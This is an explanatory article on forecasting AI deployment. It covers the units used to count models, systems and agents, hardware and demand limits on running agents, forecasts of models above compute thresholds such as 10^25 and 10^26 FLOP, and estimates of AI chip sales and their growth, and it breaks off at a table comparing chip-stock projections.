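# Forecasting how many AI systems will be deployed, and at what scale

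## What is counted, and what a forecast is made of

Forecasts of AI deployment estimate how many AI systems will be in use at a future date, who will use them, and how much work they will do. Forecasters use records of chip sales, companies' usage figures, surveys and the judgement of expert panels, and their answers range from dozens to trillions. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the future, but a good deal of it arises because forecasters count different things. One counts trained models, another counts the sessions those models are running at a given moment, and a third counts office workers with an AI licence.

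Microsoft's figures for 2026 differ widely depending on the unit counted. In January, the company reported 15 million paid seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, on its earnings call (Foley, 2026). By the middle of the year the seats had doubled, according to UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, and companies had registered nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365, a tool for tracking the automated assistants that their staff build. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* put the agent count for the quarter to September at over 50 million. These seats and agents run on a far smaller number of trained models.

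No fixed ratio converts one count into another. Across Microsoft's customers, registered agents outnumbered paid seats by about four to three. At Atos, a technology-services company that Microsoft presents as a showcase customer, 56,000 employees have Copilot and the firm runs 19,000 agents, or about one for every three employees. Registration is also weak evidence of activity, since the total may include agents that people built and then forgot.

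### Six units, one company

An AI model is a trained set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. An AI system is a model together with the software that makes it a product or service someone operates, such as the chatbot on a shop's website. A configured agent is a saved set-up, with its own instructions and permissions, that someone can start when needed. Microsoft's 50 million agents are of this kind. An agent in the stricter sense is one running session of a model that takes actions over many steps, and concurrent agents are the sessions running at the same moment. Users are people. A human-equivalent worker is a unit of output, the amount of AI work that a forecaster judges equal to one person's on tasks the AI can do.

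The following example is invented. An insurance company with 10,000 employees runs all its AI on 200 rented chips.

| Unit | The invented insurer's count | What makes up the count |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 2 | A language model it downloaded and a small fraud-scoring model it trained itself |
| AI systems | 9 | The claims assistant, the customer chatbot, the fraud filter and six others |
| Configured agents | 3,000 | Set-ups that staff have saved, most of them idle on any given day |
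| Users | 4,000 | Employees who use at least one of the systems each week |
| Concurrent agents | 600 or 160 | 600 at three in the afternoon; 160 on average over day and night |
| Human-equivalent workers | 60 to 2,000 | The same output under two conversions |

The last row is calculated as follows. Suppose each running agent writes 35 tokens a second (a token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word). An average of 160 running agents then produces about 480 million tokens a day. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, gives two ways to convert tokens into workers. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, or about 240,000 tokens, which makes the insurer's agents equivalent to 2,000 people. The second uses software tasks that METR,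 an organisation that tests AI models, had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on tasks that took a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day, which makes the same agents equivalent to between 60 and 600 people.

The rows also add up differently across companies. If a thousand insurers download the same language model and each uses it to build a claims assistant, there is still one model, but there are a thousand assistants.

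A lawyer applying the European Union's AI Act would count differently again. *Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its physical or virtual surroundings. Under *Recital 12*, such a system may stand alone or be a component of another product. The insurer's fraud filter could therefore be a system in its own right or part of the claims software, while 600 sessions of the claims assistant are still one system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) rule out applying the definition mechanically and call for an assessment of each system's own characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative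 reading. Even with a complete inventory of the insurer's software, someone would have to assess each item to reach a legal count.

### Operations, chips and memory

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. It has two stages, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes in detail. In prefill, the model processes the whole request at once and stores intermediate results for every token in it. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads those stored results back at each step. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, and memory speed usually limits decoding. Agents that work through long documents use both stages heavily.

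A FLOP is one floating-point operation, typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers, which may have fractional parts. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Some laws have rules that apply only above a set amount of training compute. Running a model takes far fewer operations per token than training it takes in total, but they add up across many tokens. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token it writes, and that it wrote about 19 trillion tokens a day in the autumn of 2025. On those figures, and counting arithmetic alone, nine to 53 days of GPT-5's output would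 use as many operations as a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common reference, the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the result an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications on paper. It also leaves out memory. Nvidia's recent GB200 and GB300 racks both move data out of memory at 576 terabytes per second, but the newer GB300 can perform 50% more 4-bit operations per second, so counting only operations makes it look better at decoding than it is.

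High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to an AI chip, holds the model's weights and the stored results for the text each session is working on. Epoch AI estimates that the weights of Kimi K2.6, an open trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 500 gigabytes, and that each session with 8,000 tokens of input adds about 280 megabytes. Hundreds of sessions can share one loaded set of weights, so "the number of running copies" is ambiguous. The same hardware can be counted as one loaded model or as several hundred agents.

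### Two limits on deployment

The number of agents running at one time has a ceiling from the hardware and another from the people and firms that want them. Each is a product of a few terms:

Hardware limit = chips × share used for inference × agents per chip × share of time busy

Demand = population × adoption rate × average number of agents running per adopter

What is actually deployed cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

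The insurer example shows how these terms interact. Suppose the insurer uses 80% of its 200 chips for inference, each chip can run four agents at once, and the chips are busy 30% of the time because staff go home in the evening. The hardware can then support 200 × 0.8 × 4 × 0.3, or 192 agents on average. Demand is 10,000 employees × 40% adoption × 0.04 agents per adopter, or 160, so demand is the limit. Now suppose staff leave agents working overnight, which raises the average per adopter to 0.1 and demand to 400. The night work also keeps the chips busier, say 60% of the time, which raises hardware capacity to 384. That is less than demand, so hardware becomes the limit. A forecaster who changes one term without adjusting the others will often misjudge whether demand or hardware is the limit.

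Agents per chip is the hardware term that varies most. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, if they ran Kimi K2.6, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 500 million a second for requests with 128,000. Across 3.4 million chips, at the 35 tokens a second that Epoch AI treats as the slowest speed users will tolerate, that is about 170 agents per chip for the shorter requests and four for the longer ones.

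The other hardware terms are better known, though not well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts global AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, including many chips outside the leading laboratories. Some delivered chips are not yet running, because customers need time to install them. The best evidence on the share used for inference covers only one company. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the inference share at 44%. For the busy share, Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-5 assumes that inference uses 5% to 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic, but that range also includes time the arithmetic units spend waiting for memory. Multiplying by that range counts the memory loss twice if the agents-per-chip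 term already allows for it.

On the demand side, the adoption rate depends on which users are counted. Foley's 15 million paid seats were about 3.3% of Microsoft's 450 million commercial subscribers, but they left out subscribers who used the free Copilot Chat, of whom Microsoft said there were "multiples more". Growth curves describe how adoption rates rise over time. The number of agents running per adopter is harder still to estimate, because a person can start many at once. *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* describes an "agent swarm" mode in which a coordinating agent splits one task among up to 300 others working in parallel.

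Epoch AI has made a calculation of this kind for the whole world, in tokens instead of agents. It multiplies the world's roughly 30 million software engineers by the 47% of developers who used AI daily in a 2025 survey, then by daily use per adopter, which it estimates from two companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The resulting estimate of demand is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the top of the range is based on a spending cap rather than average spending, and the estimate covers only software engineers. According to the supply estimates, the chips could meet the highest demand five times over if requests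 were short, but only an eighth of it if they were long.

Price connects supply and demand. When hardware is short, providers raise prices or ration use, as Anthropic did when it cut quotas at peak hours, and some demand disappears or moves to smaller models. A demand figure therefore means little without a price. Usage records from a shortage measure the hardware limit rather than demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said with the September-quarter results that customer demand still exceeded supply. As long as that is true, Microsoft's usage figures understate what its customers want.

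### Points, intervals and scenarios

A point forecast is a single number. It is almost never exactly right, so it should be judged by how far off it was. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, that error is best measured as a ratio. A forecast of 7 million is off by a factor of two whether the true value is 14 million or 3.5 million.

A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes the usual way of making one, a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster gives each uncertain input a range of values, then repeatedly draws a random value from every range and computes the result. The median of the results is the point forecast, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval. For OpenAI's computing power in December 2025, the simulation gave a median of 1.74 million H100-equivalents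 and an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

A forecaster who gives 90% intervals should miss about one time in ten, so one miss does not discredit them. A run of misses does, and so does a run of intervals so wide that they could hardly miss. A common scoring rule adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing, which for a 90% interval is twenty times the distance from the true value to the interval. Lower scores are better. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. If the truth is 550,000, that interval scores 170,000, which is better than the 300,000 scored by a wider interval of 400,000 to 700,000. If the truth is 650,000, the narrower interval scores 770,000 and the wider one still scores 300,000. The paper also gives Amazon's Trainium2 chips a point estimate of 2.5 million inside a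 "plausible range" of 2 to 3 million. This rule cannot be applied to that range, because it has no probability attached.

A forecast's interval reflects only the uncertainties included in the simulation. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The same article reports that an older method, which divides computing power by the estimated speed of a human brain, gives about 100,000, which is below the interval. There will never be a census of human-equivalent workers to check either number against, whereas Huawei or Amazon could in principle publish sales figures that would test estimates of their sales.

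A scenario is a projection that follows from stated assumptions, and it carries no probability unless its maker gives one. It is wrong if the assumptions come true but the projected result does not. If the assumptions never come true, it remains untested. Anthropic published three scenarios for the automation of AI development in 2026, which The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises. In the first, the trend stalls. Anthropic considers this unlikely, but without a number that judgement is too vague to score.

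Epoch AI's supply estimates, from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, are scenarios, one for each length of request. They don't form an interval, so there is no reason to assume the true figure is probably near the middle. It depends on how much of the world's use is short questions and how much is agents working through long files, which can't be inferred from the chip estimates.

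## Extrapolating the number of large trained models

Trained models have the best public record of all the units in the insurer's table. Developers announce them, and Epoch AI keeps a database with estimates of the computation used to train each one. Nobody has a full count of small models, so forecasters count only those trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Governments use similar thresholds. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Biden administration issued near the end of its term, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

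Two forecasts of the number of models above these lines came out five weeks apart in spring 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) started from all the computation the world uses for AI and divided it among models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the largest single training run and estimated how many others would come close to it. Both used Epoch AI's database, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

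### Dividing the world's computation into models

Kumar and Manning fitted their simulation to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, all listed as "notable" in the database. A model is notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a new state of the art or has clear historical importance. They left out 2024 because models reach the database some months after release.

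The simulation begins with the growth of all AI computation, training and inference together. Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year, but total compute grew at the same rate only if the split between training and inference stayed constant. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario projects that the total will grow 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning weighted Dean's figure three times as heavily as the historical one, which gives 4.1-fold a year (0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3), and they admit that this weighting is subjective. Each run adds random noise to the rate.

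They then estimate that 40% of that computation goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, research experiments and other uses.

To estimate the size of the largest run, Kumar and Manning looked at the share of each year's training compute that the largest model had used in the past. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. For 2025 to 2028, their simulation draws a share between 5% and 50%, weighted towards the low end because they expect more companies to train at the frontier.

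The sizes of the other models follow from a pattern in the data. Let *m* be a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run. In each year from 2017 to 2023, the share of training compute that went to models of size *m* or smaller was close to *m*^*k*, with *k* between about 0.9 and 1.1. If *k* is 1, models less than a tenth the size of the largest account for 10% of the compute, which leaves 90% for models within a factor of ten of the largest. The next tenfold band down gets 9%, and the one below it 0.9%.

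Finally, the simulation draws models at random from each band until it has used up the band's compute, and counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran this procedure 1,000 times, drawing new values for the growth rate, the largest run's share and *k* each time, and took their 90% interval from the results.

The largest run's share strongly affects the result. Kumar and Manning illustrate this with a year in which developers spend 10^30 FLOP on training. If the largest run takes half of that, each tenfold band has room for about five average-sized models. If the largest run takes a twentieth, every band shifts down to models a tenth the size, and each has room for about 56.

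The simulation projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Kumar and Manning reran it with other assumptions. Weighting the two growth rates equally raises the median for 10^25 to 195. Giving 70% to 90% of compute to training, as an Epoch AI economic model does, raises it to 221. Setting *k* between 0.5 and 0.7 gives smaller models more of the compute, which partly corrects for their absence from the database, and raises the median to 359, above the top of the original interval.

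They also ran the method on 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals contained all 24 counts they compared, which they regard as considerable evidence for the forecast. The test was not independent, though, because they had chosen the ranges for *k* and for the largest run's share by looking at those same years. Also, four of the 24 counts were zeros that almost any method would have got right.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

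A fixed compute threshold catches more models every year as the largest training run grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest run grows tenfold each year and developers release ten models a year in every tenfold band below it. Each year one more band lies above the threshold, so the number of models released above it rises by ten. The simulation gives about ten models per band when the largest run takes 28% of the year's training compute.

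| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | Total so far above 10^25 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10^27 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 10^28 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 10^29 | 40 | 100 | 10 |

Each year the frontier moves up and adds a new band above the fixed compute threshold, while developers keep training models in the earlier bands. More models are therefore added each year, but the total grows by a smaller factor each time. It triples, then doubles, then grows by two thirds. Kumar and Manning found the same pattern. Their median estimate of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP nearly doubles during 2025 and grows by 41% during 2028.

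For thresholds that move with the largest run, their medians hardly change. They expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that reach as low as 6 and as high as 35. Part of the contrast arises because their totals for fixed thresholds add up all years, while their figures for relative thresholds count only the models released in one year. In the invented example, a regulator who had to keep supervising every model the relative rule had ever covered would be supervising 40 by year four, which is still far fewer than 100 but grows over time.

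A relative threshold also stops covering models of a given size as the frontier moves. The rule would cover a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP released in year one of the example, but not an identical model released in year three. Kumar and Manning think the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute training compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Ranking models is another way to set a moving threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a "frontier" model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

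The EU has kept its fixed threshold so far. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it and that the Commission had made no commitment. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document in which the Commission de-prioritised the criteria for designating models as a systemic risk.

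### Starting from the largest training run

Epoch AI calculates the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money invested in its hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then takes the distribution of model sizes from 2010 to 2024, measured relative to the largest model, and adjusts it so that a chosen number of models fall near the top. It draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to release that year, and counts those above the threshold.

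They vary three of the inputs to make three scenarios:

| Input or result | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
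| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, so the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models grows 18% a year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, but investment then levels off after disappointing progress, and only one or two developers keep up. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many companies train models near the frontier.

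Epoch AI's researchers checked the scenarios against electricity supply and found that early versions needed too much, so they cut the 2030 investment figures by a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. Even after the cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training, while most central estimates of 2030 demand from all AI data centres are about 100. The researchers call this scenario plausible but unlikely, and its figure of 528 is better read as an outer limit than as one end of an interval. The 80% intervals they publish around each scenario leave out the three inputs that differ between scenarios, which include some of the largest sources of uncertainty.

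To test the method, they fitted it to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024. Across four high thresholds, the predictions were off by five models on average, or by 8.5 when the method was fitted only to data up to 2019. They tested a simplified version that extrapolated training compute directly, so the test did not cover the investment input.

The two forecasts for 10^26 FLOP start close together and then separate:

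| Date | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Epoch AI, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | not stated |

Part of the gap probably comes from Kumar and Manning's assumption that training's share of compute drops to 30% in 2027. Epoch AI's projection has no such drop, and its largest training run grows a little faster.

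### Checking the forecasts against known models

The best public check on Kumar and Manning's forecast is Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which has 33 entries and ends with models from mid-2025. Epoch's researchers could not rule out another 22, so the count at that point was probably between 33 and 55. This is consistent with Kumar and Manning's interval of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025, but the test was easy because about 30 such models already existed when they published their forecast.

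The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP look worse. The list has two models above that threshold, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI labels the second figure speculative and says it could be as low as 5 × 10^25. A summary of Epoch AI's findings that was online in September 2026 adds Grok 4, the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. That makes three known models, against median forecasts of seven and ten for the end of 2025. Three is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval. Epoch AI's median scenario also had the first models above 10^27 FLOP appearing about a year after the first above 10^26, which would have been early 2026. The summary lists none.

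Either developers have trained models above 10^26 FLOP without giving outsiders enough information to identify them, or they have trained fewer than the trend implied. There is evidence for both explanations.

Developers disclose little about training compute. Of the 33 models on the list, Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for nine. It gives no figure for eight others, which it includes because of their performance and their developers' hardware. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to training compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. When tested on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have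 wrongly put the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is on the list at 6.4 × 10^25. If that estimate is too low by the average error, the true figure is above 10^26.

There is also good reason to think the largest training runs stopped growing on trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller run to market pressure, since a larger run would have taken OpenAI longer. Epoch AI expected GPT-6, which came out in September 2026, to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to productively scale up post-training, the phase that refines a model's behaviour and reasoning after it has been pretrained on a large body of text. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably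 used more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the same shift at other companies, which were using a lot of compute for experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long run. Grok 4 may have strengthened the case for waiting, because it had more pretraining than any earlier model but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

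Hardware did not prevent developers from training more large models. Epoch AI puts the H100's peak at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and assumes that training achieves 20% to 60% of peak. At 40%, 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and three days to reach 10^25. OpenAI had many times that much hardware by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

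So spending on compute kept rising while the largest known run barely grew, a combination that none of Epoch AI's three scenarios includes. This weakens the forecasts for 10^26 and above more than those for 10^25, because models can keep crossing a fixed threshold even if the largest run stops growing. If the largest run in the invented example stayed at 10^27 after year two, developers would still add 20 models a year above 10^25. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were expected to cross the EU's threshold within months, which is at least compatible with the 32 that Kumar and Manning's median forecasts add during 2026.

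Growth could slow further towards 2030. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which extending them would no longer make economic sense. Developers could compensate by using more chips. One writer's forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that pretraining compute in 2031 will be only 11 times its 2028 level, or about 2.2-fold growth a year. If growth slowed to that rate before 2030, it would fall below the 4.6-fold trend in Epoch AI's median scenario.

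### What the counts leave out

Both forecasts cover notable models, and the database misses more models the further they are below the frontier. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. By the end of 2028, 10^25 FLOP could be about as far behind the frontier as 10^23 was in 2025. In that case, Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 would be too low, though by less than the fourfold gap of 2025, because the database already includes most of the models that passed 10^25 when that was still near the frontier.

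The count also depends on when a modified model is considered new. Epoch AI's projection treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. As developers put more compute into post-training, more variants could exceed that threshold. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model has exceeded it. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that OpenAI had published the training summary the EU requires for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for Sol.

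For these reasons, neither forecast is a count of the models a law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that EU rules don't apply to models available only in China, and may not apply to video generators or models that were on the market before August 2025. But the rules may apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

A count of trained models also doesn't show how many copies are running. Epoch AI's list of 33 models counts Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and OpenAI's GPT-4o as one entry each. Behemoth was still in training when Epoch added it, and nobody outside Meta could use it, while OpenAI served GPT-4o to hundreds of millions of people. In their simulation, Kumar and Manning set aside 60% to 70% of computation, including the computation that runs copies, before they count models. An estimate of the number of copies has to start from the chips.

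## Counting AI chips and projecting their electricity use

AI chip makers rarely disclose how many chips they have sold, but most of them report revenue every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price for each type of chip. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon, and estimates that their sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with more than 10 million sold that year.

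### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of the total. It reports revenue from computing hardware separately from revenue from networking equipment. Epoch AI takes the computing figure, deducts a few percent for software and cloud services, and divides the rest among chip generations using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. In the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation that followed Hopper (the H100 and H200). The price range for the GB200, the most common early Blackwell chip, is $33,000 to $42,000, and dividing the revenue by those prices gives 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

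Prices are harder to establish than revenue. Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside servers, which cost more per chip. In 2023 the analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated that an H100 cost about $24,000 by itself and $34,000 as part of an eight-chip server. Large buyers also negotiate discounts that outsiders learn about only from press reports. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips therefore extend about 1.5-fold in each direction from the median.

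In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed figures that made it possible to test the method. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China by October. Huang counted each Blackwell as two chips because it has two pieces of silicon in one package, so the comparable number is 3 million. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is 2% too low, but the error in computing power is about 8%, because it undercounted the more powerful Blackwells. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, is worth about 2.5 H100s, which are Hoppers.

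Huang's figures partly influenced the Hopper estimate. He also said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from its 4 million Hoppers, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI had attributed about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper, which at $25,000 a chip would mean 5 million chips. Its researchers then raised their price ranges for 2024 and 2025, partly because of Huang's figures. They did not explain the Blackwell gap, but they suspect that they assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set Blackwell's price too high.

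Counting Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more steps because Google designs them for its own use and buys them from Broadcom. Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's AI revenue, takes the 65% to 70% that comes from custom processors, and estimates Google's share of that. It estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and applying Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin, because 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2,500. Plausible margins run from 50% to 65%, so the price could be anywhere from $2,000 to about $2,860, and the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

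An estimate by You and colleagues that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, with a "plausible range" of 2 to 3 million, relied heavily on satellite images and company statements about two large data centres. In February 2026, Amazon reported that it had just over 1.4 million, which was below that range and made the estimate about 1.8 times the reported number. The two data centres together held about a million chips, so most of the error came from guessing how many Amazon had elsewhere. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of the computing power of an H100, so the mistake changed the world total by less than 4%.

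For Huawei, the only sources are other analysts, whose totals for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI chose the higher figure because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail and because the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

### Sold, running and retired chips

A sold chip may not be running yet. Nvidia can record revenue when it sells a chip to a server manufacturer, before a data centre has received and installed it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, although it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI allows for the delay by using earlier sales totals. A lag of one quarter implies that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025, and a lag of two quarters implies 12 million.

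Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count because it says they make little difference while sales are growing fast. Chips probably last three to six years, and by Epoch AI's growth figures, chips sold before 2024 make up only about a tenth of the stock. Retirements would matter much more if growth stopped. If makers sold 13 million H100-equivalents every year and each chip lasted five years, the stock would level off at 65 million, but a count that ignored retirements would keep rising by 13 million a year.

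The product mix within a generation is also uncertain. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together. The two chips have nearly the same computing speed, so the split hardly affects the number of H100-equivalents, but the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI estimated the split by fitting an S-shaped curve to six public clues. One was that Huang hand-delivered the first H200 to OpenAI in March 2024, which suggests that few had shipped by then. On the fitted curve, H200s rise from about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. On this estimate, the total memory bandwidth of all chips shipped so far, which affects how many agents they can run, has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

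The count also leaves out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's AI chips, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it bases this partly on the reasoning that it would probably have heard of a larger competitor.

### Which growth rate to extrapolate

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI computing power, 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both describe the computing power sold each quarter, not the total stock of chips. Emberson fitted the first rate in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published the second in October 2026. The first is higher because it includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

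The 2.5-fold rate is the better one to extrapolate, because the 2023 surge began from a small base and has not recurred. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

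Spending data give a similar growth rate. Epoch AI reports that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3).

The stock of chips and quarterly sales can grow at different rates. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales for a while, because the new chips add to a small base of older ones. In 2025, sales were 2.7 times those of 2024, while the stock tripled. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that rate. A forecaster should therefore project sales and add them up, rather than multiply the stock by its most recent growth.

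Cumulative sales reached 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025 and 20 million by December, so about 4 million were sold in the last quarter. If quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year from there, the total reaches about 49 million at the end of 2026 and 123 million at the end of 2027. Applying the same growth rate to sales for the whole of 2025 gives 53 million and 137 million. If the total instead grew 3.3-fold each year, it would reach 218 million by the end of 2027.

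The available evidence for 2026 fits the slower path. In November, Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that figure refers to the total stock and the year ended in September, the stock was then about 42 million H100-equivalents. Google's supply was growing faster than the rest. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### The AI 2027 projection

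For the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Actual sales have run ahead of this:

| End of year | Dean's estimate or projection (millions) | Epoch AI's estimate of chips sold (millions) | If sales grow 2.5-fold a year (millions) |
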